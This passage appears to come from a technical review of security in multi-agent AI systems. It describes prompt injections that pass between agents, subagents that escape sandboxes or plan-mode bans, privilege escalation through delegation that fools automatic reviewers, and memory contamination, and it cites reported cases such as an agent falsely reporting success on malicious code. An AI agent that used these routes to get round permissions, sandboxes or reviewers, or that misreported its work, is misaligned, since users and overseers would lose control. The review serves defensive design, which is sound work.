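Their test also measured wrong answers, not privileged actions. Text that openly gave instructions to automated readers failed in every system where they tried it, and the attack did not work in a code repository, where the supervisor could easily check the facts. The experiment therefore supports the first half of Triedman and colleagues' attack, in which a supervisor accepts a false report, but does not show that a current supervisor would then order a harmful action.

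### ServiceNow agents that recruited one another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work. Its Now Assist agents can find and call one another when they cannot finish a task alone. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni had exploited this feature in a demonstration to trigger privileged actions. By default, agents deployed to the same chat channel join the same team, where they can discover one another. According to AppOmni, customers often do not realise this.

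Costello set up a user who could create tickets but not read anyone else's, and hid instructions for agents in one of this user's tickets. An administrator then asked a harmless agent that categorised tickets to process the ticket. That agent recruited a second one that could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the low-privileged user's ticket, where the user could read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to send data out by email and to make a malicious user an administrator.

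Now Assist agents normally run with the privileges of the person who started the interaction. The access check therefore used the administrator's rights, which were sufficient, rather than those of the user who had written the instructions. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout.

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation. The attack requires tools that run without human approval, and a customer can require approval for risky tools or put powerful agents on a separate team. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, so it has a commercial interest in publicizing the problem, but ServiceNow's confirmation makes the basic account credible. The case shows that such an attack can work on a commercial product, but it doesn't show that criminals have used it.

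### Do models trust fellow agents more than users?

The model's own safety training might still protect a specialist from misuse. Ideally, an agent that refuses to install harmful software for a user would also refuse when another agent asks.

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested this with 18 models available in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tried to get each model to install harmful software in three ways:

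| Source of the instruction | Models that complied at least once |
|---|---|
| The user | 17 of 18 (94.4 per cent) |
| A document the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 (83.3 per cent) |
| Another agent, which had read such a document | 18 of 18 (100 per cent) |

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, but the evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest. Only one model, a version of Llama 4, refused the user every time but obeyed another agent. Two more, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, resisted the document and complied when the request came through an agent, although both had also obeyed the user.

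The receiving agent's only job was to carry out whatever the calling agent sent, so it may have obeyed more because of this role than because of any general trust in AI agents. Many specialist agents have a similar role, so the cause may not matter much for security. But it does affect the remedy, because a developer can change an agent's role more easily than a model's training.

Later studies report mixed results. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31 per cent of the time in a six-agent system, compared with 43 per cent for the most successful category of attack. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) placed a malicious agent in a chain of agents running on the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. One of its attacks usually worked, although the next agent occasionally recognised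 that the material was false and answered correctly on its own.

An agent's position in the system can also affect how much other agents believe it. Wang and Mannby found that supervisors accepted a forged report in 102 of 120 cases when it came as a subagent's result, but accepted the same report in only 18 of 39 cases when it came as a message from a peer. This is evidence that supervisors misplace trust in subagents' reports, but it is not evidence that subagents obey improper orders.

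### Why a specialist's refusal is a weak barrier

A specialist will still refuse some improper requests, but designers can't rely on this because one agent's refusal does not stop the others. In one of Triedman and colleagues' AutoGen runs, the coding agent refused to write harmful code. The file-reading agent then wrote some, with a comment warning that nobody should run it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised that a program was malicious but still reported success to the supervisor, which then told the coding agent to run the program.

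The supervisor can also ask the same specialist again. Another attempt is a natural response to failure, even when there is no attacker.

Suppose the payment specialist wrongly complies with 5 per cent of improper requests. If *p* is the chance of wrongful compliance and *n* is the number of independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The probability that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, so a specialist that seems 95 per cent reliable is more likely than not to make the payment. Even if it complied only 1 per cent of the time, the probability would be about 18 per cent.

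The same arithmetic applies to the results of Lupinacci and colleagues, who called a model vulnerable if it complied even once in up to 18 runs. A model that complied 5 per cent of the time would have about a 60 per cent chance of being called vulnerable over 18 independent runs. Their percentages are therefore relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, but they do not give the chance that a single attempt will work.

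The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. Neither assumption is probably exactly true. Suppose there are ten kinds of improper request, and one succeeds half the time while the others never succeed. The average success rate is still 5 per cent, but a supervisor that picks one kind at random and repeats it 20 times has only about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If it picks a kind at random for each attempt, the chance is 64 per cent again.

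A supervisor can also learn from refusals. If the specialist replies that it needs an invoice number or a manager's approval, the supervisor can include one in its next message, whether or not it is genuine. If the chance of success started at 5 per cent and rose by one percentage point with each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 96 per cent. Small changes to a request may alter the outcome, since Reid and colleagues list sensitivity to prompt wording among the known weaknesses of language models.

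Wang and Mannby's data roughly indicate whether errors recur on the same questions. With one forgery in Claude Code, the weaker model alone was wrong on 22 questions and the combined system on 20. They shared five of these errors, compared with about 2.4 expected if the errors were independent. With the larger set of forgeries, the overlap was 57 questions against an expected 56.7. In Codex it was 20 against 14.2, the only statistically significant difference of the three. These overlaps are closer to what independent errors would produce than to what a fixed set of weak points would. But the data concern reading errors under two different arrangements, and repeated requests to a specialist that has already refused might produce a different pattern.

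The specialist may not know that it has already refused, because Claude Code starts a fresh instance for each call and the supervisor may not mention the earlier attempts. The harness handles every call, so it could count the refusals. Alternatively, a policy check could refuse the payment however the supervisor words the request.

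## Launching a new subagent with fewer restrictions than its parent

A supervisor may be able to launch a new subagent to carry out an action that no existing subagent will. The invoice assistant's supervisor could get the supplier register edited this way if it could give a new subagent any login stored in the harness. The harness would check whether the supervisor is allowed to launch subagents, but not whether it is allowed to hand out that login. The new subagent may also be less likely to refuse than an established specialist, because the supervisor may have written its standing instructions as well as its task.

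Cloud computing can have the same weakness. Suppose an engineer may start virtual machines but may not read the customer database. If she can also choose the account a new machine runs under, she can pick one with database access and have the machine read the data for her. Attenuation, the rule that nobody may grant access they lack, would prevent this. It is simple to enforce, but it would also stop a supervisor from launching a specialist that has access the supervisor lacks. A company could instead require a separate permission to assign each account. This would allow such specialists, but somebody would have to decide which supervisors may assign which accounts.

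### A child with too many tools or too few restrictions

An agent that launches another is its parent, and the new agent is its child. A parent may give a child more tools than its job needs. Suppose a supervisor agent launches a child to add up a column of figures and gives it the supervisor's own read-only mail login. One more agent can now misuse the login, although the supervisor gains no access it didn't already have. If the child also has internet access, an attacker who misleads it can steal the mail without involving any other agent.

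A child may also escape a restriction that should have covered it, such as by running outside the sandbox that confines its parent. This can happen even when the child has only the tools its job requires. For example, a child launched to change a supplier's bank details may hold only the login for that job, even though editing the supplier register is prohibited for the whole task.

For a parent *a* and its child *c*, the two faults are:

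Excess(c) = Own(c) − Needs(c)

Escape(c) = Own(c) ∩ Forbidden(a)

Needs(c) is the set of privileges that the child's job requires. Forbidden(a) is the set of actions that *a*'s restrictions prohibit for *a* and anyone working for it. Attenuation prevents escape but not excess, because a child can have all of its parent's privileges without breaking the rule, even if its job requires fewer. Giving each child only the tools its job requires reduces excess, but it still allows a child whose job is itself forbidden.

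Some actions that *a* cannot perform are not in Forbidden(*a*), because *a* may delegate them to specialist subagents. If a harness handles missing tools and task-wide bans the same way, it will either fail to apply the bans to subagents or deny specialists the tools they need.

### Four flaws in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent program that can run a session in a sandbox and let that session launch other sessions. In 2026 its developers fixed four related flaws. The table gives their severity on CVSS, a 0-to-10 scale that security databases use to rate flaws. Scores from versions 3.1 and 4.0 of the scale are not directly comparable.

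| What a restricted agent could do | Affected versions | Fixed in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch a child with the sandbox turned off | Before 2026.3.1 | 2026.3.1 | 7.5 (CVSS 3.1), 7.7 (CVSS 4.0) |
| Launch a child outside the sandbox through another runtime, ACP | Before 2026.3.2 | 2026.3.2 | 8.0 (CVSS 3.1) |
| Redirect a sibling that had broader tools | Up to 2026.3.8 | 2026.3.11 | 8.8 (CVSS 3.1) |
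| Launch children through ACP that escaped its own limits | Before 2026.4.22 | 2026.4.22 | 2.3 (CVSS 4.0) |

According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026), an entry in its database of software flaws, a sandboxed OpenClaw session could launch a child under a different agent whose configuration had the sandbox switched off. OpenClaw did not check whether the child's sandbox setting was at least as strict as its parent's. An attacker first needed control of a sandboxed session (OSV, *CVE-2026-32048*, 2026), but a sandbox exists to contain that kind of attacker. The fix made the child inherit the sandbox.

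That release still let a sandboxed session launch a child outside the sandbox through ACP, which ran on the host machine and lacked the same check. GitLab's *GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3* (2026) lists every version before 2026.3.2 as affected, including the one that fixed the first flaw. OpenClaw now refuses any ACP launch from a sandboxed session. It also rejects ACP requests for a sandboxed child, presumably because ACP cannot provide one. Rejecting these requests is safer than launching the child without a sandbox.

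The next flaw let a properly sandboxed child use the privileges of a less restricted sibling. OSV's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (2026) explains that subagents at the bottom of the hierarchy still had the tool for controlling other subagents. OpenClaw let each of them control any subagent its parent could control, except itself, when it should have allowed only those it had launched. A subagent could stop a sibling or give it new instructions, which the sibling would carry out with its own tools.

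Exploiting this flaw required no new launch, so it also counts as a request to an existing agent with more privileges. In the reach calculation, the flaw added every sibling to the agents that a bottom-level subagent could instruct. A chart of which agent launched which would not have shown this. The developers removed the control tool from these subagents by default and limited each agent to controlling its own descendants.

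The last flaw also involved ACP. OSV's *CVE-2026-44997* (2026) describes restricted subagents whose ACP children did not inherit limits on depth, number of children, or which agents they could control or target. The flaw's score is low because it has a limited effect on data integrity and none on confidentiality. Losing the limits on control and targets is more serious because it can extend an agent's reach. Losing the limits on depth and number mainly allows more agents to run, although this also allows more attempts at getting an improper request accepted.

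These entries show why a harness must apply its inheritance rule on every path that creates an agent, although none of them records an actual attack. OpenClaw's developers added the rule to one path and then had to fix ACP twice, first for the sandbox and later for the other limits. A safer design has a single function that works out the privileges of any new agent, and every launch path must use it. A reviewer can check for this by listing every feature that starts an agent and trying the same forbidden launch through each.

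### Why OpenCode's plan mode did not bind its subagents

OpenCode, a coding agent, had a similar fault with a different cause. Its plan mode lets the main agent explore a project and propose changes without editing the files. In version 1, the main agent obeyed this restriction but could launch a subagent that edited the files.

According to a test that reproduces the fault, OpenCode stored some rules with the session and others with the agent. When it launched a subagent, it passed on only the session's rules. The ban on editing was stored with the plan agent, so the subagent didn't receive it. The fault affected the built-in general-purpose subagent and any custom subagent with default permissions. In 2026, OpenCode announced a fix in version 1.14.46.

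In a second test, a controller is allowed only to launch an executor, which reads files and runs commands. If the executor inherited all the controller's bans, it could do neither. The tests therefore require subagents to inherit a plan agent's ban on editing, but not the controller's bans on reading and running commands. A ban set on the session applies to every subagent, even one whose own rules allow the action.

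Felt and colleagues' defence for Android had the same problem, because it would have required Beer Cloud to hold a camera permission it never used directly. A ban on an agent may mean that the agent should not do something itself, or that no agent working on the task should. Software can apply the meaning the user intended only if the configuration has a separate place for each. OpenCode 1 had both places, but its developers had put plan mode's ban in the wrong one. A user who banned shell commands for a parent agent, expecting the ban to cover its subagents, would have made the same mistake.

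*fix(permission): close plan-mode bypass via subagent and bash ask path* fixes the same bypass in another harness. It replaces a general-purpose subagent with a read-only one whenever the parent is in plan mode. It also refuses commands with side effects instead of asking the user to approve them, so a hasty approval can no longer bypass the restriction.

The current version of OpenCode, version 2, has a looser rule than version 1, which offers users the upgrade (*Changelog*). According to OpenCode's *Permissions*, a custom subagent uses its own permissions, even if they allow more than its parent's. The parent's rules determine only which agents it may launch. By default, the plan agent may launch the general-purpose subagent, which may edit files. Neither *Permissions* nor OpenCode's *Agents* mentions an exception for plan mode. The developers may have kept the earlier fix without documenting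 it, but anyone who relies on plan mode should test whether the plan agent's subagents can edit files, or stop it from launching ones that can.

### Inheritance rules in three coding agents

Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and OpenCode 2 all let a subagent's definition differ from its parent's settings. The three systems differ in what a subagent receives automatically and which limits its definition can loosen.

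| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a child inherits | Most of the parent's tools, the session's permission mode and its deny rules | The current sandbox policy and the user's sandbox and approval choices during the session | Rules set for all agents, but not its parent's own rules |
| What its definition may change | Tools, connections to outside servers and sometimes the permission mode | Sandbox mode, connections to outside servers and other session settings | Any of its permissions |
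| Can a change loosen a limit? | Yes, within bounds | Not ruled out in the documentation | Yes |
| What the definition cannot override | Deny rules and plan mode | The user's choices during the session | Policies that forbid an action |

A Claude Code agent that must ask a person before editing a file can launch a subagent that edits without asking. Claude Code asks for approval in its default mode, but a subagent's definition can select a mode that approves edits automatically. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code applies the subagent's setting when the main conversation is in default mode. The automatic approval also covers moving and deleting files inside the working directory, except in protected locations.

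Claude Code limits this loosening in several ways. Since version 2.1.267, it has not let a subagent turn off permission prompts by itself. It also keeps subagents in plan mode when the main session is in plan mode, which Anthropic says prevents delegated work from bypassing review of the plan. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* listed three inherited modes but not plan mode, so Anthropic either added this rule later or had left it undocumented. Subagents from plugins cannot set their own permission mode or connect to their own servers, which is sensible because somebody else wrote their configurations.

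It is less clear whether a Codex subagent can have fewer restrictions than its parent. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a subagent inherits the current sandbox policy, but a custom agent's file may set a different sandbox mode. One example makes an agent read-only, and another gives an agent write access to the workspace. OpenAI does not state that such a file may only tighten the policy. If a user chooses a read-only sandbox during the session, Codex reapplies that choice to each new subagent, even if the subagent's file sets a different mode. The subagent's file may more easily override a read-only setting that comes only from a configuration file.

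#### When the parent has the looser settings

Inheritance protects a system only when the parent is at least as restricted as the child should be. In Claude Code, if the main session skips permission prompts or automatically approves edits, its subagents do too, even if their definitions set a stricter mode. Anthropic warns that subagents may behave less cautiously than the main agent, and inheriting a mode without prompts gives them full access to the system. Codex appears to have the same weakness, because it reapplies the user's choices to a subagent even if the subagent's file sets different defaults. A reviewer subagent defined as read-only could then gain write access after the user loosens the session's restrictions.

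PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows Use Incorrect Permissions* describes a related discrepancy in dynamic workflows, a separate Claude Code feature that launches subagents. According to the security company's report, Anthropic documented that these subagents would always run in the mode that accepts edits, but they actually inherited the session's mode, including the one that skips prompts. If the report is right, subagents that inherited the prompt-skipping mode were less restricted than they would have been under the documented rule.

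Removing a tool is more reliable than giving a child a stricter mode. A child that lacks the editing tool cannot call it in any mode, although a shell may give it another way to write files. A child's tools can also depend on how it is launched. In Claude Code, a background subagent lacks some built-in tools that it would have in the foreground, while a fork, which continues from a copy of the parent's conversation, gets exactly the same tools as the parent. A reviewer who tests only one of these launch paths may record the wrong privileges for the others.

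#### When two rules conflict

The order in which a harness applies its rules determines whether a subagent can reverse a ban. Claude Code checks deny rules before allow rules, and Anthropic states that even a very specific allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule. Deny rules set for the session also cover subagents and still apply when the session skips permission prompts.

OpenCode 2 applies the last rule that matches and puts an agent's own rules at the end of the list, so a subagent whose definition allows shell commands can run them even if the user has forbidden them for all agents. To enforce the ban, the user or an administrator has to write it as a policy, which OpenCode applies after ordinary rules and saved approvals. Policies can only deny actions, and a company's central policies override a project's configuration.

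LangChain makes software for building agents, including a product called Deep Agents. According to LangChain's *permissions*, if a Deep Agents subagent has its own file access rules, they replace its parent's. In Codex, a change titled *fix(subagents) share execpolicy by default (#13702)* made subagents share their parent's rules about commands by default.

Even a ban that no subagent can reverse may cover less than the person who wrote it thinks. Claude Code compares its shell rules with the text of a command, so a rule against one program may miss the same program invoked in a different form. Anthropic advises against treating such a rule as a security boundary and recommends a sandbox for limiting file and network access. Sandbox inheritance is therefore particularly important, because only the text rules restrict a subagent that runs outside the sandbox.

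#### Which agents a child may launch

A restriction on the types of agent a parent may launch can also fail to apply to its subagents. In Claude Code, a user can start a session as a particular agent and list the types of subagent it may launch. If a subagent's definition contains such a list, Claude Code ignores it and lets the subagent launch any type, subject to the depth limit and any deny rules. A main agent that may launch only a worker could therefore ask the worker to launch another type of subagent. A deny rule that names the forbidden subagent is safer because deny rules also apply to subagents.

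Limiting how deeply subagents can nest reduces the number of launches a reviewer has to trace. Codex allows only one layer of subagents by default, and OpenAI advises users to keep this limit unless they need more, mainly because deeper delegation is costly and unpredictable. In version 1.18.2, OpenCode stopped letting subagents launch others by default, though a setting allows it. Claude Code allows three layers by default, so reviewers have more to check. But even with one layer, a sandboxed parent can escape if the harness lets it launch an unsandboxed subagent, as OpenClaw did.

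### When an agent can edit its subagents' definitions

These inheritance rules offer less protection if an agent can rewrite the files that define its subagents. Claude Code detects changes to these files within seconds, so the next launch uses the new definition without a restart. Anthropic intends this as a convenience, and users can ask Claude to write the files. But a supervisor with write access to the folder that holds them can also change a subagent's tools or permission mode during a task.

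Claude Code's deny rules and plan mode would still apply to the altered subagent. The supervisor could also add a connection to an outside server. Since version 2.1.238, Claude Code has made such a connection from a project's agent file only if the user has marked the folder as trusted. This check protects someone who opens a stranger's project, but it would probably not stop an agent from adding a definition to a folder that the user already trusts.

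Codex has a more direct safeguard. Its project-level agent files are in the .codex folder, and OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that the built-in profile for workspace access keeps this folder read-only unless someone overrides the setting. Commands that run under the profile can edit the project but not its agent definitions. OpenCode's default rules allow edits everywhere, including agent files, so a user who wants the same protection has to add it.

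## How passed-on text and memory gain authority

An attacker can misuse a subagent without tampering with its tools or definition, because the harness may present the attacker's text as an order from the subagent's user. Suppose an email contains an instruction to pay a supplier. The mail reader returns the text to the invoice assistant's supervisor as a tool result. Models learn to treat tool results as information. But if the supervisor repeats the instruction in its message to the payment specialist, the harness delivers that message as the specialist's task, with no sign that a stranger wrote the instruction.

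### How models rank instructions

A model receives its whole input as one sequence of text. To separate instructions from information, the harness divides this text into messages and labels each with its source. The usual labels are "system" for standing instructions, "user" for requests and "tool" for whatever a tool returns. Developers train their models to give system and user messages more weight than tool results. Wallace and colleagues proposed this method in 2024 and called it the "instruction hierarchy".

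OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It ranks OpenAI's fixed rules first, followed by system messages from OpenAI, messages from the application's developer, and messages from the user. Tool results have no authority of their own, so the model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them, as when a user asks the model to follow the steps on a web page.

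Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* loosely ranks Anthropic, the operator (the business or developer that builds on Claude) and the user. Anthropic also wants Claude to treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information.

A model can't verify these labels. According to OpenAI, the application always sets them, and the user label is used both for input from people and as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". A user message therefore doesn't always come from a person.

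The same file can also have different ranks in different harnesses. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that Codex loads a project's AGENTS.md file as a user message, while OpenCode and Kimi, another coding agent, load it with the system instructions. An ordinary project file has only tool rank, because the agent reads it through a tool.

### How delegation raises the rank

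He and colleagues define "instruction privilege escalation" as a rise in the rank of a piece of text when the harness builds a new context. If P(c) is the rank at which text *c* first entered the system, and Pₖ(c) is its rank after *k* such steps, escalation has occurred when:

Pₖ(c) > P(c)

The ranks, from lowest to highest, are tool, user and system. A higher rank doesn't give an agent any new tool or login, but it makes the agent more likely to use the ones it has. Several ordinary features can raise the rank of text that an agent has read in a file:

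| Feature | How the text returns | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | As a subagent's task | User |
| Persistent goal | As a prompt that the harness repeats until the agent finishes | User |
| Scheduled task | As a request at a later time | User |
| Custom subagent | As the subagent's standing instructions | System |
| Installed skill | As a short description, and as full instructions when an agent uses the skill | System for the description, user for the instructions |

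The label here is genuine because the harness applies it. Some earlier attacks instead forge a label, for example by making a web page look like a user message.

He and colleagues demonstrated the effect in Codex with a server program whose code openly contained a backdoor. The main agent found a request in a project file to start the server, inspected the program and refused. When it instead passed the request to a subagent, the subagent started the server.

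The researchers then turned on automatic permission review, in which a second model judges whether an action is safe or matches what the user wanted. The reviewer rated the action as high risk but allowed it, wrongly concluding that the user had explicitly approved it. It had read the main agent's message to the subagent, which had a user label and was worded like consent. No part of the system compared that message with what the user had typed.

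He et al. attribute the main agent's and subagent's opposite decisions to the change of label. But the subagent also received the order without the file in which the main agent had found it, and ran the program without first inspecting it. A cleaner test would change only the label and keep the context the same. This matters to designers because correct labels might not make subagents as cautious as the main agent if they still lack its context.

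### Results in six coding harnesses

In the main tests, the attacker controlled only the files in a project, and the user asked for help setting up and starting a harmless to-do application. The researchers tried to achieve 13 harmful aims, such as stealing a key, deleting a database or opening remote access, with up to ten attempts at each. They left the harmful code in plain text so that a model that read it could recognise it.

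Three known attacks that did not use delegation mostly failed. The most successful achieved seven of the 13 aims in Gemini CLI, but none of the three achieved any in Claude Code, Codex or Kimi. None got past automatic review in the three harnesses that offer it. With delegation, the researchers achieved all 13 aims in every harness, with or without review. Each aim needed only one success in ten attempts, so the success rate per attempt is more informative:

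| Harness and model | Without review (per cent) | With review (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.7 | 37.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 61.7 | not offered |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 61.7 | 59.1 |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 64.9 | not offered |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.5 | not offered |

These rates come from few runs, because the researchers seem to have stopped at the first success for each aim. Codex's 100 per cent is based on 13 runs, and a true rate of 80 per cent would produce 13 straight successes about one time in 18. Claude Code's two rates, 13 successes in 41 attempts and 13 in 35, are too close to show that review helped the attacker. The rates are also a poor way to compare harnesses, because He and colleagues used a less direct approach for Claude Code, which was more likely to refuse a project file's explicit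 instruction to delegate.

Most unsuccessful attacks failed before the supervisor passed the harmful task to a subagent. In Claude Code without review, the supervisor passed on the task in 13 of 41 attempts, and all 13 attacks then succeeded. Across the configurations, an average of 97.3 per cent of attacks succeeded once the task had been passed on. One Claude Code subagent deleted a database before warning the user and asking whether this was intended. The supervisor's judgement was therefore the main barrier, but a success rate of about one in three is still useful to an attacker whose project many people open.

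He and colleagues state that the attack does not rely on prompt injection and that every component may behave exactly as its developers trained it to. This is plausible for the subagent, but less so for the supervisor, which delegated the task because of an instruction in a file. A user who asks for help setting up a project probably wants the agent to follow the project's setup instructions, so the file may have some delegated authority, but that authority would hardly extend to installing a backdoor. The attack is better described as a prompt injection in which the injected instruction gains authority when the supervisor passes it to the subagent.

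#### Text that becomes a system instruction

Text can gain more authority if an agent saves it in a custom subagent's definition, because the harness loads the definition as system instructions. The definition also remains for later sessions. He et al. first used delegation to install such a definition, which worked in 46.2 per cent of trials in Claude Code and in every trial in Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode. The harnesses did not check who had written the definition.

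They then tried two kinds of definition in nine configurations: six harnesses without review and three with it. When the definition openly described the harmful change, the attack succeeded for 55 of the 117 combinations of aim and configuration. OpenCode's subagent carried out all 13 aims, while Claude Code's refused every one. When the harmful code was in a separate file, which subagents tended not to read, the attack achieved every aim in every configuration. Claude Code's subagent refused plainly harmful instructions despite their system rank, but followed instructions whose harm was not obvious.

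The average success rate per attempt with a separate file was 80.3 per cent, which appears to exclude failed installations. In Claude Code with review, the rate was 76.5 per cent, so the chance of both stages succeeding would be about 35 per cent if they were independent. Codex's rate fell from 100 to 72.2 per cent with review, which He and colleagues attribute to its reviewer inspecting the newly added code. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer is more useful when it examines what the code does than when it relies only on apparent approval.

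#### Goals and scheduled tasks

He et al. also achieved all 13 aims through persistent goals in Codex and scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. They tested two of these routes without review because Claude Code hides the text of scheduled tasks from its reviewer, and Codex hides the text of goals. Hiding this text prevents the reviewer from treating it as the user's approval, but also withholds the reason for the agent's actions.

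He and colleagues do not propose a remedy, but Qwen Code's handling of goals suggests one. Its harness only reminds the agent that a goal exists, and the agent fetches the text through a tool, so the text presumably keeps the rank of tool output. This approach is harder to apply to delegation, because a subagent needs at least one instruction it may follow. The harness could deliver the user's own request as the task and attach everything the supervisor adds as lower-ranked material. This requires a structured handoff that keeps the two separate, because supervisors usually combine them in a single message.

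### How one parent can contaminate every descendant

A subagent may also inherit some of its parent's memory. For Cai and colleagues, memory includes the current conversation, documents the agent has retrieved and notes it has saved between sessions. Their model has three kinds of inheritance:

- full, in which the child receives everything in its parent's memory
- partial, in which the child receives a part that the parent selects
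- none, in which the child starts without any of its parent's memory.

In Claude Code, a fork inherits nearly all of the parent's conversation. An ordinary subagent inherits almost none of it, although its task message may repeat parts.

With full inheritance, a hostile instruction in the first agent's memory reaches all of its children, which then copy it to their own children. A single email could therefore influence agents that don't handle mail. The damage is greater if those agents have more tools than they need. With partial inheritance, the instruction stops spreading wherever a parent doesn't select it.

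Giving a subagent less of its parent's context reduces its exposure to hostile text, but does not prevent any that gets through from gaining authority. Everything passed to a fresh subagent arrives as an assigned task, whereas a harness that copies whole messages from the parent can preserve their original labels.

Cai and colleagues showed that a subagent in OpenClaw can inherit a rule from the main agent. They gave the main agent a rule to open a certain file whenever someone used a particular word, then had it launch a subagent to tell jokes about history. When they used the word with the subagent, it opened the file, although nobody had given it the rule directly.

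The subagent also reported changes made to the file after launch, which shows only that it opened the file again. The researchers take this as evidence that inheritance is "live", although they model inherited memory as a snapshot taken at launch.

The researchers repeated their attacks with models from five other companies and concluded that the fault lies in the framework. They did not report success rates.

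Cai and colleagues also examined two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero. The three differed mainly in the kinds of subagent they could launch:

| | OpenClaw | Hermes | Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of subagent | Single-task and continuing conversation | Single-task only | Single-task only |
| Inherited memory | The parent's full context for continuing subagents | What the parent includes in the starting instructions | What the parent includes in the starting instructions |
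| Updates to memory after launch | None | None | None |

Hermes also asks the user to confirm some critical commands, which it detects by keyword. Cai and colleagues say Hermes and Agent Zero are safer mostly because they have fewer features. Subagents in both systems inherit little by convention, but no rule enforces this. A later version of either system that added persistent subagents could therefore develop the same problem as OpenClaw.

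### Why a child keeps a stale copy

Suppose the supervisor launches a payment subagent and gives it bank details from an email. The accounts employee later tells the supervisor that the details are false. The supervisor corrects its own memory, but the subagent still has the old details and may use them.

In the notation of Cai and colleagues, m(a) is the memory of parent *a*, m(b) is the memory of child *b*, and t₀ is the time of launch. With full inheritance:

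m(b) = m(a) at t₀

If nothing updates the child's copy, a hostile instruction later removed from m(a) stays in m(b). Partial inheritance has the same weakness, because even a small selection can become outdated. The parent also may not learn what a child has changed until the child reports back.

The experiment supports this only indirectly. The main agent read a shared file marked as safe and recorded that it had verified the file, while a subagent changed the contents. The record remained even though it was no longer true. Programmers know this as a timing fault, in which something changes between a check and the action that depends on it. The experiment shows that agents can have conflicting views of the same file, but it doesn't test whether a child keeps following a hostile instruction after its parent has deleted it. The claim that it does comes from the model, and seems right for any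 framework that never updates a running child.

### Selecting and revoking memory

To limit contamination, Cai and colleagues propose choosing a child's memory according to the child's role. The framework would divide the parent's memory into segments and label each by sensitivity, for example as public, local to a task, or privileged. Each role would have a clearance, and a child would receive only the segments its clearance covered. In the OpenClaw demonstration, the subagent telling jokes would not have received the rule about the file, because that rule was local to the main agent's task.

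The researchers acknowledge that this depends on accurate labels at the time of writing, and they leave labelling to future work. This is a serious gap, because hostile text might influence its own label if a language model assigns it. Someone would also have to decide how to handle a segment that mixes a user's request with material from an email.

Accurate sensitivity labels would not fully prevent contamination, because they determine who may see a piece of text, not whether an agent should believe or obey it. A hostile email may contain nothing confidential, so the framework could correctly label it as public and pass it to every child agent. The framework would need a second label for where the text came from, which is the information that delegation loses.

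For stale copies, Cai and colleagues propose a shared log of changes to memory. The framework can add entries but cannot alter old ones. Before acting on an inherited item, a child checks whether the parent has revoked it since the launch. An item *c* that the child received at time t₀ is valid only if:

the log contains no revocation of *c*'s segment at any time t > t₀

This rule as written covers only revocations. It would also have to cover updates to apply to the paper's shared-file example, in which the subagent changed the file and nobody revoked it.

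Because a model might skip the check or ignore its result, Cai and colleagues suggest a stronger version in which the framework blocks any change based on outdated material. But the log is useful only after someone has noticed the hostile text, and it cannot undo a payment that has already gone through. A child may also have restated the instruction in a note or a task for another agent. Revoking the original segment would not affect the restated version unless the framework had recorded the connection between them.

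Cai and colleagues explain how each remedy would have stopped their demonstrations, but they do not report any tests of the remedies.

### What developers tell models about relayed approval

Under Anthropic's constitution, an instance of Claude that directs other instances acts as their operator, their user or both, and should treat what they return as information instead of instructions. A supervisor that followed this rule would resist the attack by Triedman and colleagues, in which a subagent's false error report redirects the supervisor. The rule protects subagents less, because it gives the supervisor's messages the same kind of authority that He and colleagues exploited.

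When a user's message contains text attributed to the operator or Anthropic that Claude can't verify, Anthropic wants Claude to generally trust it no more than the user's own words. Claude can be less wary of text that would make it more cautious than of text that would unlock something. Anthropic wrote this guidance about operators and users, but it would also suit relayed approval. A payment specialist could safely accept a supervisor's message that the employee has cancelled a payment, but should want evidence before accepting that she has approved one.

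OpenAI's rules focus on the scope of a task, meaning the goals a model may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must ask. In the October 2025 edition, a model may launch subagents only if its instructions authorise it. The model must ensure that all subagents, including those launched by other subagents, work within the same scope and obey later changes such as an order to stop. Only the original user or developer may approve a wider scope.

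Under this rule, a supervisor cannot widen a subagent's scope by claiming the user has agreed. But the subagent may be unable to apply it, because the supervisor's claim can carry the same label as a message from the user. OpenAI recommends keeping the scope in a structured record, with entries such as permitted tools, a time limit and a maximum cost, so that the surrounding platform can enforce it.

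A real approval can also be less informed than it appears. An employee who approves a plan in the main conversation may not know which subagents will carry it out or what they will be told to do. In a post about agents, Anthropic acknowledges that subagents raise new questions about how users can understand and steer work that no longer appears as a single thread.

### What training can and cannot guarantee

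Neither company claims that its models always follow these rules. OpenAI wrote that its production models did not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. Two studies cited by He and colleagues, *IHEval* and *Control Illusion*, found that models often follow the ranking unreliably when instructions conflict.

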